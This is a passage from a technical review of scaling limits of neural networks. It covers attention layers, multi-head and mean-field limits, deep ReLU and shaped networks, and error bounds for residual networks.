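The master theorem for random networks does not cover such layers, because it needs every average over coordinates to converge to a fixed number. Sakai and colleagues prove what happens instead. Let $h$ be a vector that the network computes from Gaussian vectors and scores, such as the output of an attention layer, and let $\psi$ be a bounded, sufficiently regular function. Then, as $n\to\infty$,

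$$\frac1n\sum_{\alpha=1}^n\psi(h_\alpha)\to\mathbb E\big[\psi(Z)\,\big|\,\mathring p\,\big],$$

where $Z$ again stands for one typical coordinate and $\mathring p$ is the list of limiting scores. The limit is an average over coordinates with the scores held fixed. It is a function of the scores, so it is itself random. In the two-token example, the fraction of output coordinates above 1 settles on a value between 7.9% and 15.9%, and the random scores determine which.

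The limiting scores are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. If $c_{ij}$ is the limiting average product of the coordinates of tokens $i$ and $j$, and the weights are scaled as above, two scores in the same head have covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\mathring p_{ij},\mathring p_{i'j'})=c_{ii'}\,c_{jj'}.$$

Two tokens with a correlation of 0.9 therefore have similar scores for any third token. Scores in different heads are independent.

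The scores are also independent of the Gaussian variables that describe a single coordinate, because one coordinate contributes only about $1/\sqrt n$ to a score. We can therefore simulate the limiting layer by drawing the scores first and then the values. Given the scores, the output is Gaussian. Averaged over the scores, it is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. For one head and two uncorrelated tokens, the excess kurtosis tends to 0.12 as the layer widens, rather than to zero as in a fully connected network.

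The proof requires that the network use the query and key matrices only to compute scores, and that no score use the same matrix for its query and its key. It covers a single attention layer. Sakai and colleagues say that extending it to stacked layers, and especially to training, is difficult.

They tested the formula on sequences of four uncorrelated tokens, comparing the distribution of one output coordinate across random networks with the predicted limit:

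- With two heads, the gap between the distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, shrank steadily as the width grew from 16 to 1,024.
- At width 256, the prediction fitted layers with one head and layers with 256 heads.
- With the head dimension fixed at 64, the prediction also fitted layers of 1, 4 and 16 heads. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes square weight matrices, but it is closer to how engineers build transformers.

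These tests follow a single coordinate, so they confirm more directly that its distribution is non-Gaussian than that averages over a whole layer are random. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) had already found in *Infinite attention* that the output of a single head of dimension 1,000 was clearly not Gaussian. With 100 heads, a Gaussian fitted the output well.

### Dividing the scores by n

One way to restore averaging is to divide the dot product by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$. The score is then an average, and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt n$. In the two-token example, one standard deviation of the score difference covers the following range of weights:

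| Coordinates $n$ | Attention weight, $1/\sqrt n$ scaling | Attention weight, $1/n$ scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 1,024 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.489 to 0.511 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.496 to 0.504 |

Yang proposed this scaling because it lets the master theorem apply to attention. Agazzi and colleagues prove that the layer then approaches its Gaussian limit with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, provided the limiting Gaussian variables are not degenerate. They point out that a proof for the usual scaling would require a central limit theorem with explicit error bounds instead of their law of large numbers.

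The drawback is that all scores go to zero, so every token gets the same weight $1/s$ and the layer just averages the values. One remedy is to initialize the query and key matrices to be equal. Each score then converges to the average product of the two tokens' coordinates, which is 1 for a token with itself and 0 for two uncorrelated tokens. In the two-token example, each token would give itself a weight of $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$ in every wide network.

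Hron and colleagues prove that even with this remedy, random attention layers with fixed attention weights cannot imitate convolutional layers. The covariance between a convolutional layer's outputs at two positions pairs each neighbour of the first position with the corresponding neighbour of the second, left with left and right with right. With fixed attention weights, the covariance is a sum over all pairs, weighted by the product $A_{ai}A_{bj}$, so left neighbours also mix with right ones. Random attention weights can avoid this because each head can attend in one direction, the same at both positions. The average of $A_{ai}A_{bj}$ over heads is then nonzero only for matching pairs.

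### Letting the number of heads grow

The other remedy keeps the scores random and averages over heads. Hron and colleagues prove that the output of an attention layer becomes Gaussian as the widths, the head dimension and the number of heads go to infinity. The output's covariance between tokens $a$ and $b$ contains the averages $\mathbb E[A_{ai}A_{bj}]$ instead of the weights of any one head.

The effective number of terms in this average is the number of heads $H$, not the width. In the two-token example, with wide heads and the sum over heads divided by $\sqrt H$, the mean squared output varies between random networks by 20% with one head, 7% with 8 and 2% with 96. The excess kurtosis of the output falls as $0.12/H$.

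Sakai and colleagues object that practical models use only about 1 to 128 heads, far fewer than the number of coordinates, so the infinite-head limit misses effects that real layers have. In the example, the limit would describe a layer with 96 heads fairly well but a layer with a single head poorly.

Softmax also adds computation, because the average of $A_{ai}A_{bj}$ has no closed form. Hron and colleagues replaced softmax with the identity function, which uses the scores as weights. In finite networks on CIFAR-10, this change improved accuracy when they also normalized the layer's output. Their best infinite-width attention kernel classified 80.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 80.4% for the best earlier kernel of a similar type.

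### What happens to the heads during training

The results so far concern random weights. Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, apply dynamical mean-field theory to transformers that train by SGD. They find different limits depending on which dimension grows:

| What grows | Scaling | Heads in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Head dimension, with a fixed number of heads | scores divided by $n_H$ | identical |
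| Number of heads, with a fixed head dimension | scores divided by $n_H$ or $\sqrt{n_H}$ | distinct |
| Head dimension and number of layers $L$ | scores divided by $n_H$, each layer's contribution divided by $\sqrt L$ | identical, with all scores zero throughout training |

As the head dimension $n_H$ grows, gradient descent can change an attention score by order one in two ways. The score can be an average over the $n_H$ entries, with each key and query entry moving by order one, or it can keep the $1/\sqrt{n_H}$ scaling, with each entry moving by order $1/\sqrt{n_H}$. Both work for one step, but after two or more steps the backward signals under the $1/\sqrt{n_H}$ scaling diverge as $n_H$ grows, unless the initial key and query weights are smaller. Without smaller initial weights, a stable limit therefore requires dividing by $n_H$.

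All heads then behave identically, so a layer with many heads computes no more than a layer with one. Their scores start at zero, and their updates depend on averages over the coordinates of a head. These averages are the same in every head. The same mechanism makes the middle layers collapse under $1/n$ scaling, except that here the coordinates within a head still differ from one another.

Bordelon and colleagues tested this on image transformers with 16 heads, after 2,500 training steps on CIFAR-5M. The variance of the scores across heads fell as $1/n_H^2$ when they divided by $n_H$ and did not fall when they divided by $\sqrt{n_H}$. Vyas and colleagues had earlier observed that attention weights in μP transformers, which use the $1/n_H$ scaling, become similar across heads and model sizes.

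If the number of heads grows while the head dimension stays fixed, each score remains random, and each head follows its own path during training. The distribution of these paths over heads becomes deterministic, as do the averages over heads and the network's outputs. The heads therefore play the role that neurons play in the earlier networks.

For small transformers with two layers and head dimension 4, the squared difference between the outputs of a network with $H$ heads and those of the $H \to \infty$ limit scaled as $1/H$ early in training. Later in training, it decreased more slowly with $H$, as in other μP networks. Bordelon and colleagues could not feasibly compute the true limit, so they approximated it with the averaged outputs of the widest networks.

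**Growing the depth.** In a transformer with $L$ layers, each layer adds its output to its input. Dividing each contribution by $\sqrt L$ preserves the random structure of the initial network, but the weights inside each layer then change by an amount that vanishes as $L$ grows. If the head dimension also goes to infinity, the scores start at zero and stay there, so attention remains a plain average over tokens. Dividing by $L$ instead lets the attention weights learn, but the random contributions to the initial network then vanish in the limit, and large networks learn more slowly at first.

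### Heads as particles

If the token vectors keep a fixed size while the number of heads grows, each head has a fixed number of parameters, like a neuron in a two-layer network. The layer's output is an average over heads, so mean-field theory applies almost unchanged. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, use this theory to study a single softmax attention layer. They assume that the distribution of heads converges during training and prove that its limit then has the lowest possible loss. The theorem also requires the starting distribution to cover the whole parameter space, along with further technical conditions.

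Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, study transformers with infinitely many layers, each with its own distribution of heads. They fix the key matrices to keep the equations well behaved. Training reaches a global minimum if the initial loss is small enough and the tangent kernel of the attention layers satisfies a positivity condition, which holds for many kinds of token distributions.

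Engineers rarely train transformers with the plain gradient descent that these theories describe. They use Adam or AdamW, which rescale the step for each weight, and AdamW also shrinks all weights a little at every step. Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, prove a limit for AdamW. With each head's contribution divided by $LH$, the difference between a finite transformer and its limit is at most of order

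$$\frac1L+\frac{1}{L^{1/3}\,H^{1/2}}.$$

The constants do not depend on the number of tokens. The proof requires the shrinking of the weights, which keeps them within a fixed bound throughout training. Going from 8 to 64 layers reduces the second term as much as quadrupling the number of heads. Even with a fixed number of heads, the error vanishes as the depth grows. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for residual networks in general, with a layer's hidden width in place of the number of heads.

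Gibson and Reisinger leave out normalization, fully connected layers and causal masking (which prevents a language model from using later tokens to predict earlier ones). Their token vectors also keep a fixed size, whereas in most transformers the size grows with the number of heads $H$. The limit that Bordelon and colleagues derive for growing $H$ allows for that growth, but their derivation is not rigorous and covers Adam only through rough scaling arguments.

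### Does it matter whether heads differ?

If all heads are identical in the limit, the model loses any benefit of having several. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) reports such a benefit in a transformer block with fixed word vectors from the language model GPT-2. Splitting the same total key dimension among several heads gave much higher test accuracy than using a single head, and the best results usually came from 4 or 8 heads. Several heads helped even though each query in the task needed information from only one position.

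Bordelon and colleagues trained small language models on web text for 10,000 steps with Adam. Adding heads helped about equally under both scalings of the scores. Increasing the head dimension helped much more when they divided the scores by $\sqrt{n_H}$, which keeps heads distinct. This scaling has no stable infinite limit, but it may be the better choice for models of practical size.

Additional heads can also do harm. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified attention layer whose training can be solved exactly. The layer's heads specialize in stages, and those with nothing left to learn add variance that persists unless the normalization of the attention weights suppresses it. Such redundant heads are harmless in some other learning problems.

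More heads are not always better for a fixed number of weights. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) compares otherwise identical language models with few wide heads or many narrow ones, dividing the attention scores by the square root of the head dimension. On a long-text retrieval benchmark scored from 0 to 100, models with 3 billion weights reached 35.9 with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 50.9 with 8 heads of dimension 512. Pretraining loss and results on short texts hardly changed. The larger models had only one training run per design, and in models with 0.6 billion weights the average gap of 10 points was not much larger than the variation between runs.

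Wider keys and queries contributed more to this gain than wider values. The number of heads that located the relevant text was similar in all designs, so the extra heads in designs with narrower heads mostly did other things. All of these models kept at least four heads, so the results support wider heads but not the single effective head of the infinite-dimension limit.

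## Very deep networks: accumulated deviations and averaging across layers

The limits so far mostly kept the number of layers fixed while the layers grew wider. Each layer then adds a deviation of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the total over a fixed number of layers stays small. With a hundred layers or more, the total depends on how the network combines these deviations. In a plain fully connected network, they compound multiplicatively. In a residual network, each layer adds a small step to its input, so the deviations add up and can average out across layers as they do across neurons.

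### How deviations multiply

Consider a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers of width $n$ and Gaussian weights of mean 0 and variance 2, the critical value at which the average signal neither grows nor shrinks. Let $S_\ell=\frac2n\sum_i\sigma(h_{\ell,i})^2$ be the squared signal norm after layer $\ell$, scaled so that it equals the variance of the next layer's pre-activations. Given $S_{\ell-1}$, the pre-activations in layer $\ell$ are $\sqrt{S_{\ell-1}}\,g_i$ with independent standard normal $g_i$. The ReLU passes positive factors through unchanged, so

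$$S_\ell=S_{\ell-1}\,F_\ell,\qquad F_\ell=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n2\max(g_i,0)^2.$$

Each term $2\max(g_i,0)^2$ has mean $2\cdot\frac12=1$ and mean square $4\cdot\frac32=6$, so its variance is 5. The factor $F_\ell$ averages $n$ such terms, so it has mean 1, variance $5/n$ and second moment $1+5/n$. The distribution of the $g_i$ does not depend on the earlier layers, so the factors are independent and their second moments multiply:

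$$\frac{\mathbb E[S_L^2]}{S_0^2}=\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^L\approx e^{5L/n}.$$

With 100 layers of width 10,000, the second moment of the squared norm is 1.05 times its squared mean, so the standard deviation is 23% of the mean. With 100 layers of width 100, the ratio is about 131, and the standard deviation is 11 times the mean.

*The Neural Covariance SDE* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2022) gives the whole distribution of $S_L/S_0$ when $L$ and $n$ grow together with $L/n\to t$. The ratio approaches $e^X$, where $X$ is Gaussian with mean $-\frac52t$ and variance $5t$. At $t=1$ the mean of the ratio is 1, but the median is 0.08 and only 13% of networks exceed the mean. As in the product of 100 factors of 0.5 or 1.5, a few very large values keep the mean well above the typical value.

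The logarithm of the product is a sum over layers, so it should self-average if there are enough layers. Its standard deviation is $0.89/\sqrt t$ times the magnitude of its mean, so it is predictable only in networks much deeper than they are wide. At $t=100$ the logarithm is $-250\pm22$, so almost no signal is left.

### The order of the limits

The limit of $(1+5/n)^L$ for large networks depends on how the width $n$ and depth $L$ grow. If the width goes to infinity first, the limit is 1 for every $L$, and the law of large numbers holds at each layer. If the depth goes to infinity first, the expression diverges. If both grow with $L/n$ fixed at $t$, it approaches $e^{5t}$. A network with a million layers of a million neurons each is therefore about as random as one with 100 layers of 100 neurons each. The infinite-width theory describes networks where $L/n$ is small, which a large $n$ alone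 does not guarantee.

If the layers differ in width, the sum of $1/n_\ell$ over the layers replaces $L/n$. One layer of width 10 adds as much to this sum as 100 layers of width 1,000, so a single bottleneck can account for most of the sum even in a deep network.

Depth also changes the output distribution, which becomes a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, as it does after a bottleneck. At $L=n=100$ its excess kurtosis is about 390, compared with zero for the Gaussian process of the infinite-width limit.

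### The tangent kernel in deep networks

At a fixed depth, the neural tangent kernel becomes deterministic as the network widens. The kernel is a sum of one contribution per layer of weights, but these contributions are too strongly correlated for their fluctuations to average out in a deep network. The contribution of layer $\ell$ is a product of the forward factors of all layers before $\ell$ and the backward factors of the layers from $\ell$ on. Each contribution therefore contains about $L$ random factors, and the contributions of neighbouring layers share nearly all of them.

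Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove that for critical ReLU networks

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)]^2}\quad\text{is of order}\quad e^{5L/n},$$

up to constant factors that do not depend on $L$ or $n$. The kernel therefore stays random if $L/n$ stays above zero, even when depth and width both go to infinity. The weights need not be Gaussian. Any symmetric distribution with a density and a finite fourth moment will do. The proof writes the kernel as a sum over paths through the network and counts how often the paths share connections.

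*Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* found that gradient independence also fails in this case. An inactive ReLU neuron blocks both the forward and the backward signal, so a layer that happens to have many active neurons strengthens both. For a layer of width $n$, the average product of the forward and backward factors is therefore $1+1/n$, whereas independent factors would give 1. Over 100 layers of width 100, this correction alone multiplies some expected values by 2.7.

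Hanin and Nica also study how the kernel changes in the first training step on a single example. For an input with $d$ coordinates, the expected relative change is of order

$$\frac{L^2}{n\,d}\,e^{5L/n}$$

times the learning rate. At fixed depth it goes to zero as the network widens, which is why wide networks of this kind keep a fixed kernel. If $L$, $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, it does not go to zero, so deep networks can learn features even in the parametrization that freezes the kernel of shallow ones. However, training becomes numerically unstable when $L/n$ is not small. Hanin and Nica therefore conjecture a useful regime in which the ratio is small but not zero.

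### Ordered and chaotic starting weights

Everything above assumes weights of variance $c=2$. For ReLU, each layer multiplies the mean squared backward signal by $c/2$ on average, so the signal vanishes with depth if $c<2$ and explodes if $c>2$. Theorists call the weights ordered in the first case and chaotic in the second, and they call the boundary $c=2$ the edge of chaos.

Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, measured how much the tangent kernel varies across random initializations in each phase. They drew 200 random ReLU and tanh networks for each combination of depth, width and weight variance. In the ordered phase, the kernel varied little at any depth. In the chaotic phase, its variance grew exponentially with the depth-to-width ratio $L/n$ across different widths. At the edge of chaos, the variance also grew exponentially, as Hanin and Nica had proved.

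Their later paper, *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, derives exact limits for ReLU networks whose biases start at zero. For an input dimension equal to the width, its formulas give these relative standard deviations of $\Theta(x,x)$:

| $L/n$ | Ordered ($c<2$) | Edge of chaos ($c=2$) | Chaotic ($c>2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.7 | 7.4 |

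The zeros hold only in the limit. At finite width, the ordered kernel varies somewhat, and more so as $c$ approaches 2.

An ordered network has a predictable kernel because most of its layers contribute very little to it. With $c=1.5$, the mean squared backward signal falls by a quarter at each layer. The forward signal from the input has also faded by the time it reaches the last layers. The kernel therefore comes mostly from the biases of the last few layers.

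In ordered networks, the kernel is predictable, but it takes almost the same value for every pair of inputs, which makes it hard to fit different labels. In Seleznova and Kutyniok's experiments, ordered networks with 20 layers mostly failed to reach a low training loss, while chaotic ones remained trainable at greater depths.

The same experiments, on 128 MNIST images at width 256, followed the kernel during training. It changed little at any depth in the ordered phase, but changed more in deeper networks in the chaotic phase. The result for ordered networks is weak evidence that the fixed-kernel theory describes their learning, since many of the deep ones hardly learned. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* later trained 20-layer networks of width 300 with the Adam optimizer. Their kernel changed noticeably in the ordered phase too, and generally grew larger for pairs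 of images from the same class.

### Shaped activations

Even at the edge of chaos, a deep ReLU network produces highly correlated pre-activations for different inputs. In the earlier example, the correlation for two perpendicular inputs rose from 0 to 0.605 over three layers. The same recursion gives about 0.996 after 100 layers. Li and colleagues find that the correlation approaches 1 even faster in finite networks. The random fluctuations shrink as the correlation approaches 1, so a correlation that drifts close to 1 by chance rarely moves away again.

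One remedy from earlier experimental work is shaping, which means bringing the activation function closer to the identity. Li and colleagues work out how close it has to be. They give the ReLU a slope of $1+a_+/\sqrt n$ for positive inputs and $1+a_-/\sqrt n$ for negative ones. With $a_+=0$, $a_-=-1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the function multiplies negative inputs by 0.99 and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

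The bend in such a function raises the correlation by an amount of order $1/n$ per layer, the square of the difference in slopes. Random fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt n$ per layer come on top, with signs that vary from layer to layer. Over a number of layers proportional to $n$, both add up to order one. In the limit, the correlation $\rho$ between two inputs follows a stochastic differential equation, an equation of motion with a random push at every instant:

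$$d\rho=\Big[\frac{(a_+-a_-)^2}{2\pi}\big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}-\rho\arccos\rho\big)-\frac12\rho(1-\rho^2)\Big]dt+(1-\rho^2)\,dB_t,$$

where $t$ is the layer number divided by the width and $B_t$ is Brownian motion. The first term in the brackets comes from the bend. The other terms do not depend on the activation function and appear even in a linear network.

If the slopes differ by order $n^{-p}$, the bend contributes a total of order $n^{1-2p}$ over $n$ layers, which stays of order one only when $p=\frac12$. For $p<\frac12$ the correlation jumps to 1 immediately, and for $p>\frac12$ the network behaves like a linear one.

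Shaping therefore keeps inputs distinguishable, but the kernel stays random. Shaping also reduces the noise in the squared norm, because a nearly linear neuron contributes $g^2$, with variance 2, instead of $2\max(g,0)^2$, with variance 5. At $L=n$ the second moment is $e^2\approx7.4$ instead of 148. In simulations with 150 layers of width 150, the equation closely matched the distribution of correlations over random networks, while the deterministic prediction of the infinite-width theory got both its centre and its spread wrong.

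Smooth activation functions $\varphi$ with $\varphi(0)=0$ and $\varphi'(0)=1$ can be shaped by replacing $\varphi(x)$ with $s\,\varphi(x/s)$, where $s$ is proportional to $\sqrt n$. With this shaping, the squared norm blows up at a finite ratio of depth to width with positive probability exactly when $\frac34\varphi''(0)^2+\varphi'''(0)>0$. For tanh this expression is $-2$, so the blow-up has probability zero. All these results concern random weights before training.

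### Residual networks: adding instead of multiplying

In a residual network, a vector $h$ with $D$ coordinates passes through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. We call $D$ the embedding dimension. In the version that *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* analyses, each layer has $M$ hidden neurons:

$$h^\ell=h^{\ell-1}+\frac1{LM}\sum_{j=1}^M v_{j,\ell}\;\sigma\Big(\frac1D\langle u_{j,\ell},h^{\ell-1}\rangle\Big).$$

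Neuron $j$ reads from the vector with weights $u_{j,\ell}$ and writes to it with weights $v_{j,\ell}$. An attention head can take the place of a neuron.

The size of the steps determines whether the sum over layers averages. Suppose that each layer's contribution, before scaling, has a systematic part of 0.5 and an independent random part with standard deviation 1:

| Scale of each step | Systematic part after $L$ layers | Random part after $L$ layers |
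|---|---|---|
| $1/L$ | 0.5 | $1/\sqrt L$ |
| $1/\sqrt L$ | $0.5\sqrt L$ | 1 |

These are the same two scalings used for the neurons within a layer, now applied across layers. Steps of order $1/L$ add up to an average, while steps of order $1/\sqrt L$ leave noise of order one.

Layers differ from neurons in that their order matters, so the whole network does not reduce to a single average. Neighbouring layers do play nearly the same role, because the vector hardly changes from one to the next. The deviations of many neighbouring layers cancel, and the vector moves as if each layer made its average contribution. With $s=\ell/L$ as a continuous depth, the limit is the differential equation

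$$\frac{dh}{ds}=\mathbb E\Big[v(s)\,\sigma\Big(\frac1D\langle u(s),h\rangle\Big)\Big],$$

where the average runs over the neurons found at depth $s$. The backward signal obeys a similar equation from the output to the input.

*The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* compares this with stochastic gradient descent, where many small steps on random examples add up to a smooth path. The step size $1/L$ corresponds to the learning rate and the number of neurons $M$ to the batch size. Larger batches make each step less noisy, but many small steps with small batches average out the noise just as well.

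Zero-mean weights stopped deep plain networks from training under $1/n$ scaling, but they do not prevent training here. Each layer's average contribution starts at zero, so the untrained infinite network passes its input through unchanged, and the skip connections carry the forward and backward signals to every layer.

### Error rates in depth, width and embedding dimension

For a fixed embedding dimension and a fixed number of training steps, *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* proves that a finite network differs from its limit by at most order

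$$\frac1L+\frac1{\sqrt{LM}}.$$

The term $1/L$ is the error from replacing a smooth path with $L$ steps. The term $1/\sqrt{LM}$ is the sampling error of an average over all $LM$ neurons in the network. Earlier bounds had $1/\sqrt M$ instead, so they were small only for wide layers, even in deep networks.

The proof uses the twin argument from the two-layer case, where each neuron now has a share of $1/(LM)$. The theorem assumes smooth units whose contributions change at a bounded rate.

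The experiment used ten training examples, $D=10$ and 100 steps of gradient descent, which brought the loss close to zero. The measured output error matched $0.15/L+0.22/\sqrt{LM}$. By this formula, the error is about 0.024 for 100 layers with one neuron each and 0.004 for 100 layers with 100 neurons each. Ten layers with 1,000 neurons each also have 10,000 neurons in total, but their error is 0.017 because their steps are coarser.

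In practice $D$ is large too, and this makes the sampling harder. A neuron's backward signal is $\frac1D\langle v_j,b\rangle$, where $b$ is the backward signal of the vector $h$. This is a sum of $D$ zero-mean terms divided by $D$, so the entries of $v_j$ need a size of order $\sqrt D$ for the signal to be of order one. Each coordinate of $h$ then averages $LM$ terms of size $\sqrt D$, which gives the error

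$$\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac D{LM}}.$$

The theorem for this case requires $M$ to be at least proportional to $D$ and assumes that large gradients are clipped. The paper's experiments on 2,100 trained networks of different shapes agreed well with the rate as long as $D/(LM)$ was not large. When it is large, errors can compound from layer to layer, as in plain networks.

Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, let the embedding dimension go to infinity as well. The error becomes

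$$\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac D{LM}}+\frac1{\sqrt D}.$$

The output then approaches a deterministic value, while the coordinates of $h$ remain random and behave like independent draws from one distribution, as the neurons of a wide layer do before training. The last term is the error of averages over these $D$ coordinates. A larger $D$ therefore reduces this error but increases another, and the limit requires $D/(LM)$ to go to zero. In the paper's experiments, networks with a constant $D/(LM)$ followed a different limit.

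Engineers usually scale $M$ in proportion to $D$. Chaintron and colleagues cite the Llama 3 language models, where $M/D$ lies between 3 and 4. With $M=4D$, $\sqrt{D/M}$ is 0.5 however wide the network is. Adding layers adds terms to the average, and with $L=80$ layers $\sqrt{D/(LM)}$ is 0.056.

For a fixed number of parameters $P$ (of order $LMD$), the bound is smallest when $D$ is of order $P^{1/3}$ and $LM$ is of order $P^{2/3}$. The error then falls as $P^{-1/6}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many parameters. This rate matched the measured errors in $h$. The output was more accurate, and the paper conjectures that its error depends on $D/(LM)$ rather than on the square root of that ratio. The best rate would then be $P^{-1/5}$, with $L$ of order $P^{1/5}$ and both $M$ and $D$ of order $P^{2/5}$. Ignoring constants, a network with $10^{10}$ parameters would have 100 layers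 and $M = D = 10{,}000$, and each of the three errors would be 0.01.

The weak point of these results is their constants, which in the proof for large $D$ grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and examples. The analysis also leaves out normalization layers, which most large networks use.

### Steps that leave noise

Multiplying every step by a factor $\alpha>1$ amplifies the random part of the initial weights. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* bounds the error at fixed $D$ by order

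$$\frac1\alpha+\frac1L+\frac\alpha{\sqrt{LM}},$$

where the limit is now a simpler network in which each layer depends linearly on its weight changes. The weights move only by order $1/\alpha$, so individual neurons no longer learn new features, although the vector $h$ still changes by order one. With $LM=10{,}000$ and constants left out, the best choice is $\alpha=10$, with an error of 0.2, compared with a sampling error of 0.01 at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=\sqrt{LM}$ the noise does not shrink at all. The steps are then of order $1/\sqrt L$ for fixed $M$, and the forward pass is a random path even at infinite depth.

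The network as a whole can still be predictable despite such noise. Yao and colleagues study residual networks of width $n$ in which each layer has a single weight matrix and its step is scaled by $1/\sqrt L$. Each coordinate of $h$ follows a random walk through the layers, which becomes a Brownian motion in the limit. The mean square over the $n$ coordinates changes by a random amount of order $1/\sqrt{Ln}$ per layer, and over $L$ layers these changes add up to order $1/\sqrt n$. This total does not depend on depth, whereas in a plain network the deviation is of order $\sqrt{L/n}$.

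They prove that, before training, the mean squared error for each coordinate's distribution is of order $1/n+1/L$, so the width $n$ and depth $L$ can go to infinity in any order. For training, they take the width to infinity first.

### Gradient independence in residual networks

The small effect of weight reuse before training comes from a single direction. Given the forward pass, the vector $W_\ell^\top g_\ell$ that layer $\ell$ sends backwards (where $g_\ell$ is the backward signal arriving at the layer) is a fresh Gaussian in every direction except that of the layer's forward activations.

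Yao and colleagues conclude that the larger effect during training fades with depth, but a linear network is a counterexample. Let the width be infinite, let each layer's step be of order $1/\sqrt L$, and let the starting vector have mean square 1. By the chain rule, a small gradient step on one example changes the output by $-\alpha\mathcal L'$ times the tangent kernel. The mean squares of the forward and backward signals each grow by a factor of $1+1/L$ per layer in their own direction, so their product is about $e$ at every layer. The input, hidden and output weights each contribute $e$ to the kernel, for a total of $3e\approx8.2$.

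If the backward pass uses an independent copy of the hidden weights, only the part of the backward signal that travelled along the skip connections still matches the true signal. The contributions are then $1$, $e-1$ and $e$, which sum to $2e\approx5.4$. The difference from the true total does not shrink as $L$ grows.

Their estimate of order $1/L^2$ per layer counts the trace that a layer's weights leave through the update of the layer just before it. The skip connections also carry this trace through the updates of all earlier layers, up to $L$ of them. The matching loss curves in their CIFAR-10 experiments are compatible with the linear example, where the altered step still lowers the loss, but more slowly.

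Using the same weights $v_j$ in the forward and backward pass also matters with steps of order $1/L$. A neuron's reading weights $u_j$ move in proportion to its backward signal $\frac1D\langle v_j,b\rangle$, and the neuron then writes to $h$ with the same $v_j$. The sum over neurons therefore contains terms $\frac1Dv_j\langle v_j,b\rangle$. For independent entries of variance $D$, their average is $b$, the direction that changes the loss. If the backward pass used an independent copy of $v_j$, the average would be zero, and training the reading weights would not lower the loss at first. Averaging over many layers removes the noise around $b$ but not $b$ itself.
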